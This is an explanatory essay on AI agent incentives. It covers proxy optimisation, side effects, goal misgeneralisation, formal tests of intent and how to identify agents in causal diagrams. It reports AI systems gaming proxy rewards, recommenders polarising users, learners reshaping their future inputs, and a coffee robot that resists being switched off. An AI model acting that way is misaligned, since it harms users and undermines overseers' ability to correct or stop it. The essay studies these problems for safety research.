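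The second theorem gives a condition under which harm is guaranteed: for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a *compact* set, here meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, optimising any proxy that leaves something out eventually drives people's utility below any given level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy, and one way of optimising it, for which this does not happen.

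Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

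The table below applies these formulas to an invented starting point. Each attribute has a minimum of 0, and the proxy is revenue plus engagement.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy utility | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
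| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage. Overall utility rises with it at first, then falls below where it started. Someone who checked the system early would correctly conclude that the proxy was working well at that point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with what they call *sensitivity*, the utility people gain from an attribute per unit of the constraint it uses up. At the start, revenue has three times the sensitivity of diversity, so shifting attention towards revenue increases overall utility. When revenue and diversity are at 5 each, their sensitivities are equal, and any further shift loses more utility than it gains. They prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve people's overall utility. The guarantee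 holds only while those attributes still have the highest sensitivities.

The loss in the recommender example stops at 14.1 in the table, whereas the theorem allows unlimited losses. Attention use depends on the square of diversity, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. Losses can grow without limit only if lowering an attribute keeps freeing resources however far it falls.

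The assumption most open to doubt is that every attribute competes with every other. Users who feel good about a community may return more often and see more advertisements. The recommender would then have a welcome control incentive to protect some of their well-being, because it would contribute to revenue. Other things people care about may not compete with revenue at all, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the recommender to reduce them.

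When an agent competes for a resource, it can behave much as if it were hostile to the things its reward leaves out. The water program takes all 10 units from the wetland, and it would take more if there were more. But it takes the water only because the crops can use it. If the crops could use only 8 units, the program would have an incentive to take 8 and no incentive to take the last 2.

### When every option earns the same

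It has no incentive to leave those 2 units in the wetland either. It could pour them into a ditch and earn the same reward.

Suppose the program also controls a floodlight beside the field. The light doesn't affect the crops, and running it doesn't reduce the program's reward, so an optimal policy can leave it on or off. There is no side-effect incentive on the light because at least one optimal policy leaves it at its baseline setting, whatever that was. Resetting the light doesn't change the reward, so there is no control incentive either.

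The reward only *permits* a change to the light, because at least one optimal policy makes the change but not every one does. It creates no incentive to change the light or to leave it alone, since an incentive would require every optimal policy to do the same thing. The indifference that Amodei and colleagues describe applies to both the vase and the floodlight, since neither appears in the reward. The vase is in more danger because the action that breaks it also saves time.

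The agent is free to change the floodlight but has no motive to, and this lack of motive does little to protect the floodlight. When the reward is the same either way, the choice may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the options, or on the random numbers with which training began. Suppose there are 20 such switches and the agent sets each by tossing a coin. The chance that it leaves all 20 as it found them is about one in a million, so it will almost certainly change some despite having no incentive to change any.

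In the worst case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, a robot raises an attribute in the proxy at a tiny rate ε while lowering a neglected attribute at the rate 1/ε. With ε at 0.01, it destroys 100 units of the neglected attribute for each hundredth of a unit it gains of the other, and the proxy still goes up. If the designers must guard against every robot that improves the proxy, their best option is to switch the robot off immediately, which yields nothing.

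They call this result unsatisfying and assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers a neglected attribute only to raise the proxy. An efficient recommender may reduce diversity to increase revenue, but not otherwise. This is an assumption about how the robot optimises, and the proxy doesn't enforce it, because it doesn't penalise waste that leaves the rewarded attributes unchanged. Efficient behaviour seems a reasonable guess only when waste takes time or effort.

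When two actions earn an agent exactly the same reward, a small change in either reward gives it an incentive to choose one over the other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one for irreversible side effects based on the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. An agent that earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal might have two routes, one that pushes a box into a corner and a 12-step route that doesn't. If the corner route also takes 12 steps, the agent may trap the box but has no incentive to. If it takes 11, the agent has an incentive to use it, and the trapped box is a side effect. If it takes 13, the agent has an incentive to use the other route.

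The reward does not depend on the box in any of these cases. A difference of one step determines whether the best policy traps the box, spares it or could do either. Testing the agent in a room where sparing the box is slightly quicker may therefore reveal little about what the agent will do in another room.

### Goals that merely correlated with the reward

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises the reward its designers wrote down. A real agent learns its behaviour through training, which can instil a goal that was correlated with the reward but differs from it. The agent may then try to change a variable that the reward never depended on.

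This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes it as an agent keeping its capabilities but pursuing a new goal in situations unlike those in training. It differs from ordinary confusion because the agent is still competent.

*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises several older demonstrations. In the best known, agents played levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They learned to head right instead of seeking the coin. In a similar experiment, agents learned to go to the upper-right corner of a maze, where the cheese had always been, and ignored the cheese when it was somewhere else.

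In CoinRun, the reward depended on collecting a coin, which the level designers placed at the right-hand end of every training level. Reaching that end was therefore a side effect of collecting the coin, but the agents learned it as their goal.

Training may do little to correct this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a *proxy goal* as one that calls for similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. If the situations that separate the two goals are rare in training, a policy that pursues the proxy goal is still approximately optimal. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1 level out of 1,000, and collecting it is worth 1 point. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.001 points per level on average. Standard training maximises average reward, which fixing this mistake would barely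 raise.

The paper instead proposes minimising the agent's largest shortfall in any level, compared with the best that an agent could achieve there. The rare level then counts as much as the common ones. This can help only if training can find or generate such a level.

A larger experiment shows that agents can learn quite systematic preferences even where their reward does not depend on the choice. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its target, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents trained on one target, and the other 96 trained on one target and then on another. Each training maze for these agents contained a single object, so their reward never depended on choosing one object over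 another.

Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some in a colour and shapes the agents had never seen. They ran each pair 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first. Each agent's choices came close to a consistent ranking of the objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

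In these rankings, shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses attracted agents most strongly. The rankings also depended on the agents' training history. Features of the first target continued to attract agents after the second stage of training, even when the second target didn't share them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

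The floodlight's setting could be random, but in these mazes training settled the choices that reward left open in a regular way. Brown and Young could predict much of the outcome from an agent's training history. This is encouraging for forecasting what an agent will pursue, but less so for replacing earlier goals through later training. The agents were small networks in toy mazes. Brown and Young point out that today's leading AI systems also go through several stages of training, but their experiment doesn't measure how far early goals persist in such systems.

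It is fairer to call an agent "motivated" when it has a learned goal than in any of the earlier cases. The CoinRun agent steers around obstacles to reach the right-hand end. When the coin is on the left, the agent has no incentive to go right under a causal diagram drawn with the designers' reward. If we replace the reward in the diagram with the learned goal, the agent has a control incentive on whatever helps it reach the right-hand end.

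The designers know which reward they wrote, but they have to infer the learned goal from behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour only later. The agent's understanding of its surroundings does not reveal its goal either, since an agent could know exactly what a coin does and still run past it. The paper cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent with robust abilities in an environment must have learned how cause and effect work there, but the proof takes the agent's goal as given.

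## Does an agent intend its side effects?

An incentive is a feature of a task, whereas an intention explains a particular choice. To say that a recommender intended to polarise its users is to make a claim about why it chose the posts it did. Lawyers and philosophers have long distinguished what people aim at from what they merely foresee. Researchers have turned this distinction into a calculation that applies to machines as well as people, because it doesn't depend on feelings.

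Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will destroy Alice's car, and it does. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still start it if something else were going to destroy Alice's car. So Bob intended to collect the insurance, but not to destroy the car.

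### Would the agent still bother?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already stated this idea formally. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative that earns less, and Y a set of variables. The agent intends to influence the variables in Y if

E_π′[U_{Y_π}] ≥ E_π[U]

and no smaller set drawn from Y meets the same condition. The right side is the reward the agent expects from what it actually does. The left side is what it would expect from the alternative if the variables in Y still took the values they have under π. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent's only reason for preferring π was its effect on Y. (Unlike the test for a control incentive, this one keeps the effect and changes the policy.)

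The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Suppose first that Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis could leave the bomb at home and still get his 100, so he intends to kill Rufus. The two deaths together also meet the inequality, but they are not a minimal set because Rufus's death alone is enough, so Sibella's death is a side effect.

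Now suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. If only Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 50 by staying at home and 100 by planting the bomb. The same holds if only Sibella were going to die anyway. Louis would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both were going to die anyway, so the two deaths form a minimal set, and he intends both.

Minimal sets can also exclude something the agent plainly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job each give her a utility of 10, and studying reduces her utility by 1. If she were guaranteed good grades, she would get the job without needing to study. Good grades are therefore a minimal set by themselves, so the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. The problem goes away if the model has a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment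 that the grades give her, but thinking to add one takes some ingenuity.

Which effects count as intended also depends on the alternative used for comparison. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same but pleases his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. The analyst therefore has to choose an alternative, much as the test for an impact incentive requires a baseline.

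Ward and colleagues refine the definition to cover particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with a video app running, which earns the recommender its highest possible reward. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an outcome as intended only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. By that definition, the recommender doesn't intend the user to watch unless the user is asleep, which is the one case it can't influence. Ward and colleagues instead hold outcomes fixed only in the circumstances where doing so matters, and require this set of circumstances to be minimal too. Under their definition, the recommender intends the user to watch in the cases where its choice of video affects whether they do.

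On their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome, at least in its own model of the world. But an agent can cause an outcome without intending it, as Bob did when his fire damaged Alice's car.

### Additive and subtractive intent

The thesis that introduced the impact incentive calls this *additive* intent, because it adds the effect on Y to the alternative policy. It also defines *subtractive* intent, which removes the effect from the policy the agent actually follows:

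E_π[U_{Y_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U]

Again, Y must be minimal. The agent has subtractive intent if losing its influence on Y would make its policy no better than the alternative. Subtractive intent is closer to a control incentive, which also starts from the optimal policy. But a control incentive requires only that the reward change, whereas subtractive intent requires it to fall to the alternative's level.

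The table shows the results of both tests for the recommenders from earlier: model A, where polarisation doesn't affect clicks; model B, where it does; and the version of model B with a bonus (here worth 1) for a click rate of 0.13.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from outrage posts | 0.12 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Reward from calm posts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Calm posts, with polarisation as after outrage posts | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 |
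| Outrage posts, with polarisation as after calm posts | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Control incentive on polarisation | No | Yes | No |
| Additive intent to polarise | No | No | Yes |
| Subtractive intent to polarise | No | No | No |

Model B has a control incentive on polarisation, but under either definition it doesn't intend to polarise anyone. Outrage posts get most of their extra clicks through polarisation, but they would get slightly more clicks than other posts even without it, so polarisation is only part of the reason Model B chooses them.

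This result can change if we redraw the diagram with a separate variable for the direct appeal of the posts. Giving calm posts both the appeal and the polarisation of outrage posts raises their click rate to 0.19, but neither change is enough alone. The two variables now form a minimal set, so the recommender intends both, although it behaves exactly as before.

The bonus version has the opposite combination. There is additive intent, because calm posts would earn the bonus if users were going to be polarised anyway. But there is no subtractive intent or control incentive, because outrage posts would earn the bonus even without the polarisation.

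Despite these differences, both kinds of intent have the same diagram test as a control incentive, which is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. Without such a path, holding the variable fixed never changes the reward. Any set that meets the condition with the variable in it would also meet it without the variable, so the variable can't belong to a minimal set.

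An agent therefore never intends a pure side effect, meaning one with no path to the reward, such as polarisation in model A. This doesn't extend to every side-effect incentive. In the bonus example, polarisation has a path to the reward, and the recommender can intend it, in the additive sense, without having a control incentive on it.

Means, unlike side effects, lie on a causal path to the agent's goal, so the agent can intend them. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. The robot intends to stay on as well as to deliver the coffee, because it would not resist if it were certain to stay on anyway.

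### Mistaken agents

We identify an agent's incentives using a model of the world as it is, but to identify its intentions we need the agent's own model, which may be wrong. In an example that both papers borrow from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, another Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

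If a recommender's model wrongly predicts that angry users click more, the recommender can intend to make users angry even though anger doesn't increase clicks. It can't intend to change users' opinions if its model leaves them out, even if changing them does increase clicks.

Since researchers often can't read an AI system's model of the world, Ward and colleagues also define intent by behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that this matches the definition based on beliefs if the agent responds optimally to every such change, and prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original earns strictly more.

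Ward and colleagues apply this to the CoinRun agents. When experimenters put the coin in front of an agent that had learned to head right, the agent kept running, so it hadn't been heading right in order to get the coin. Agents that trained with coins in many places did change course, which is evidence that they intended to get the coin. Strictly, the experimenters would have to test every minimal set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible.

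### Inferring the intentions of language models

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on the language model GPT-4 by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

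In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana and continued if the user mentioned an apple.

A third demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have led GPT-4 to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. Either way, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already had the knowledge.

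Later experiments give more reason for caution. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted one sentence into a model's reasoning as it chose moves on a grid, claiming that its second choice was the correct move. In the 201 cases where this differed from the move the model eventually made, the model's preference switched every time its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or above. This is a blunter intervention than mentioning an ambulance, but it shows how easily added text can change an action. A better test of intent would also add sentences about outcomes that shouldn't matter, and check that the model's action stays the same.

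Language models rarely word an answer the same way twice, so it is also hard to decide what counts as a different action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a method that first works out how an abstract description of the action would change in another situation, then turns the changed description into a specific action.

Other researchers try to infer an agent's desires and beliefs directly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested a program that inferred these from the first half of a simulated agent's path. The researchers then altered one inferred desire or belief and compared the program's predicted goal with the goal a simulated agent pursued after the same change. The agent's goal was among the program's top five predictions in 33–47% of cases, which is well above chance but much too unreliable for assigning blame.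 Real systems also have no simulator to check the predictions against.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead presents a method for judging an autonomous system after an event. The method gives the system one score for its agency and another, an "intention quotient", for how intentional its behaviour looks. When the evidence from the event is inconclusive, the method generates similar scenarios and pools the results. Allowing an inconclusive verdict seems sensible because these tests depend so much on the details of the situation.

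### Double effect

The moral counterpart of this distinction is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a person to cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The entry traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker in self-defence can be justified if one doesn't intend the death. The doctrine doesn't excuse every side effect, because the good must also outweigh the harm.

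The main objection is the problem of closeness, which a version of the trolley problem illustrates. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever diverts it onto a side track with one man on it. In the ordinary version, his death is a side effect, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main track, and the five survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. He now seems to be a means of saving them, and people typically find pulling the lever less acceptable.

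But the trolley stops because it hits the man, and his death contributes nothing further. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that whoever pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the death is intended. They suggest using a single variable if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. That is reasonable advice, but whoever draws the model still decides whether the death counts as intended. A company could likewise describe its users' agitation as a means of getting clicks, and their unhappiness at being agitated as a side effect.

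### Oblique intent

Criminal law deals with this partly by extending intention to some side effects. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a plane owner who puts a bomb on his own aircraft for the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. In England and Wales, a jury may find that he intended their deaths if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he realised this. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*, and they call his intent to get the insurance money *direct intent*. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adopted at least in part, has a similar category for people who act "knowingly".

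The formal definitions above cover only direct intent, as Ashton shows in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021). Suppose the payout is worth 100 to the owner and an afternoon of shopping is worth 1. If the passengers were going to die anyway, he would still gain 99 more from the bombing than from shopping, so under those definitions he doesn't intend the deaths.

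Ashton therefore adds a second definition. An agent that takes action a in order to bring about an outcome o obliquely intends a side effect s if

P(s | a) > C or P(s | a, o) > C

where C is a threshold close to certainty. The second condition covers long shots. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But if the owner's plan succeeds, they will certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

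The agent's reward doesn't appear in this definition, so a court wouldn't need to know exactly what an algorithm values. Ashton considers oblique intent especially important for algorithms, because they seem more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect than as an aim. Under this definition, model A obliquely intends to polarise its users if it predicts that it will do so.

The main objection is that oblique intent covers too much. A father in a burning house may throw his child from a window, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the child would otherwise die. A surgeon may be certain to injure a patient while saving the patient's life. Neither seems to deserve the same treatment as the plane owner. One proposed amendment would exempt people whose purpose is to avoid the kind of result they cause. The law can also excuse such acts on other grounds, such as necessity,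 but then the definition of intent alone no longer separates the guilty from the innocent.

Oblique intent may also cover too little when the agent is a machine, because it requires the agent to foresee the harm. Ashton points out that some learning algorithms master games without explicitly predicting the results of their actions. A recommender of this type could polarise millions of people without foreseeing it. The company that runs the recommender might well foresee the polarisation, and could be reckless or negligent even if neither the company nor its software intended harm.

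### Blame and harm

Intent explains why an agent acted and helps to predict what would make it stop. Paying Bob in advance would save his garage, but telling him that Alice's car is doomed anyway would not. Intent also matters for blame, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately, by how much more likely an action made the outcome than an alternative would have. They reduce the blame if the alternative would have been worse for the agent, so someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying gets little blame. Suppose that outrage posts turn 30% of users into extremists and calm posts turn 10%. If showing calm posts would have been no worse for the recommender, its blameworthiness is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, whether or not it intended to radicalise anyone.

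Intent also doesn't determine how much harm an agent does. Model A doesn't intend to polarise its users and the bonus version of model B does, in the additive sense, but their users end up equally polarised.

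## Can the same behaviour count as control in one model and a side effect in another?

In the calculations so far, we assumed we know which part of a system is the agent and what its reward is. Two people who disagree about this can both draw accurate diagrams of the same software, and one will find a control incentive where the other finds a side effect.

### One learner, two diagrams

The thesis that introduced the impact incentive illustrates this with a Q-learning example that it credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner gives each action in each situation a score that estimates the reward that will follow. It adjusts the scores as rewards come in and picks the action with the highest score, except when it occasionally experiments.

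Suppose the recommender in model B, where polarisation increases clicks, is a Q-learner. After enough training, it scores calm posts at 0.12 and outrage posts at 0.19, so it shows outrage posts.

If the whole learner is the agent, it is rewarded for clicks. A path runs from the posts through the user's polarisation to the clicks, and resetting polarisation to its calm value lowers the click rate from 0.19 to 0.14. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on polarisation.

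But we could also define the agent as only the part of the program that compares the scores. Its reward is then the score of whichever post it picks. That score is already in a table when the agent chooses, so resetting the user's polarisation afterwards leaves the reward at 0.19. In this diagram the clicks are just another consequence of the decision, and polarisation is a side effect.

The software, the posts and the users' opinions are the same in both diagrams. The diagram of the score-comparing part is accurate, but it doesn't show how precisely the recommender can influence users. Suppose the recommender can choose posts of any intensity from 0 to 1, and a user's polarisation ends up equal to that intensity. Suppose also that people click most at a polarisation of 0.6, because calmer users get bored and angrier ones leave. The scores will then peak at 0.6, and the recommender will bring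 its users to exactly that point. In model A, polarisation doesn't affect clicks, so it ends up wherever the most clickable posts leave it.

### An actor and a critic

Some learning systems have this division built in. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor component chooses actions and a critic component predicts how much reward each will bring. Everitt and colleagues use this design as an example of agents that behave as if they had a control incentive, even though they have none under the single-agent definition.

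The actor's utility is Y, the critic's score for the action the actor takes. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the reward that follows, so the critic does best by predicting R accurately.

Suppose such a system runs the recommender. The user's opinions don't lie on any path from the actor's choice to its score, so the actor has no control incentive on them. Polarising users doesn't improve the critic's score either, since a correct prediction of 0.12 scores the same as a correct prediction of 0.19. Yet together they will polarise users whenever this brings more clicks, because the critic learns which posts lead to more clicks and the actor shows those posts.

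Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *Discovering Agents* that Christiano raised this problem in 2019. He pointed to an apparently reasonable diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is ordinary machinery. According to that diagram, the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. Kenton and colleagues agree that this conclusion is wrong.

In their own analysis, they find two agents, the actor and the critic. The control incentive is defined for a single agent, so it doesn't apply. They say that a version for several agents would need to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. Another option is a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and its scores. A single agent's action then affects the world, which determines the reward, and the expected control incentive appears. The less detailed diagram gives the better answer here, which is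 a little awkward for a method that depends on accurate diagrams.

### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues propose finding the agent by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

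Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it will start going left.

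A variable's *mechanism* is the rule that determines how it depends on its causes. Here the experimenters changed the mechanism that places the cheese, and the mouse's mechanism, its policy, changed in response. Kenton and colleagues add a node for each mechanism to the diagram and draw an arrow wherever one mechanism responds to another. The mouse's policy also responds to the ice, because a mouse that slipped three quarters of the time would do better to aim away from the cheese.

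To separate ends from means in another experiment, suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The procedure labels a variable as a decision if its mechanism adapts for the sake of something downstream, and as a utility if a decision's mechanism ultimately adapts for its sake. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

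This approach explains why the score-comparing part of the Q-learner is a poor choice of agent. Suppose users change, so that calm people now click more than angry ones. If the scores are frozen, the program keeps showing outrage, but if the learner can retrain, the scores change and it switches to calm posts. So the learner needs its training, not just the comparison, to adapt to how its posts affect the world.

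Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats. An existing thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. By their definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. They say the same of most policies learned from reward, which are frozen after training.

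### A path missing from the diagram

The analysis also revealed a problem with a proposal in *Agent Incentives*, which Tom Everitt co-wrote before he worked on *Discovering Agents*. The proposal was to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The diagram has no arrow from the influenced opinions to the predicted clicks, so it seems to rule out a control incentive on those opinions.

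But companies commonly fit the user model to past clicks, which depend partly on how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions. If outrage posts had bored people instead of stirring them up, the data would have been different, and so would the model's predictions and the recommender's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how posts change opinions, though the original diagram has no path showing this. Kenton and colleagues say this can be interpreted as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

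They think the predictions in the earlier paper were probably meant to be produced in a different way that avoids the problem. But both versions have the same diagram, so a designer can't tell from the diagram alone which one is safe. They conclude that the tests are reliable only when the mechanisms of decisions are the only ones that respond to other mechanisms. This is a serious restriction, because modern systems contain many components fitted to data about people.

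### What the experiments leave open

The procedure's results depend on the list of variables it starts from. If the list omits the real utility, the procedure labels the utility's direct causes as utilities, and if the list omits the real decision, the procedure labels the decision's direct effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables are chosen, and that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

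The analyst also has to decide which things are mechanisms and which are ordinary variables. A Q-learner's scores could be either, because they are part of the rule by which the learner picks posts but also a quantity that the score-comparing part maximises. According to the thesis that presents the Q-learning example, more research is needed on how much this choice matters. The procedure has moved the disagreement from which part is the agent to which variables are in the model. This is progress, since once people have fixed the variables, they can at least agree on what an experiment would show.

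The procedure also fails in some cases. If a robot and the person it assists have the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. It can also overlook an agent whose decision affects its own utility only by changing how someone else behaves.

The guarantee also assumes that experimenters can impose any rule on each variable and let every agent adapt to it. That may be feasible in a simulation, but experimenters cannot impose a rule on how the public responds to news.

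### Short-sighted objectives and longer-sighted training

The behaviour a diagram predicts can also depend on whether it includes the whole training process. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that affect their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender judged on its predictions can do better by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

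"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive *hidden* from a learner if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. The paper's concern is that a seemingly harmless change to the training method could reveal the incentive even if the stated objective stays the same.

One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward.

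| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns an extra 0.5 now but 1 less in the next round. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −0.5. The learners' objective counted only the current round, so they should have defected. In a diagram of one round, the effect on the next round is a side effect.

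With a standard training method, the learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated. Each learner's objective was still its reward in the current round, but those that had cooperated in the previous round had an advantage in the selection. If the diagram represents the learners and the selection process as one agent, that agent can get a higher reward by influencing the state in which the next round begins, so it has a control incentive on that state.

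Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any selection. In 3 of 5 runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although its objective counted only the current round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the learner's tendency to repeat its last move. It mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked better than it was, and the learner behaved as if it were planning ahead.

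A similar pattern appeared in a prediction task. The learner had to predict two random numbers that were both zero on average, so the best prediction for each was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number raised the average squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round, but it made the next round easier by removing the variation in the other number. Learners predicted close to zero without selection, but with selection and a large population they often made the higher predictions despite the immediate loss.

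Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the article interested them. In 20 runs, each with 20 recommenders, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. Since Krueger and colleagues built influence into the simulation, the results can be used to compare training methods, but not to estimate how easily real readers change.

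The proposed fix was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its investment. This brought behaviour close to normal in the two simple tests, but it didn't work on the simulated news site.

These experiments were small, but they are relevant to a strategy still in use. Later training methods such as MONA limit how far ahead an agent optimises, which works only if nothing else in training rewards longer-term effects. Carroll and colleagues later qualified the advice to keep systems short-sighted. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but some influence, such as clickbait, brings a reward in a single step. They also note that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted.

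They also prove a result for a simple class of models in which a system can permanently change a person's preferences and its reward depends on the person's preferences at the time. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could ever earn without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to make the change.

### Counting side effects as incentives

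The problems so far come from trying to separate control from side effects. Carroll and colleagues instead use a definition that includes both. An objective creates an incentive to influence a person's preferences if every optimal policy π* satisfies

P(ξ | π*) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

where ξ is the path the person's preferences take over time and π_noop is a policy of doing nothing. In words, the best policies all make some future preferences more or less likely than they would have been if the system had done nothing.

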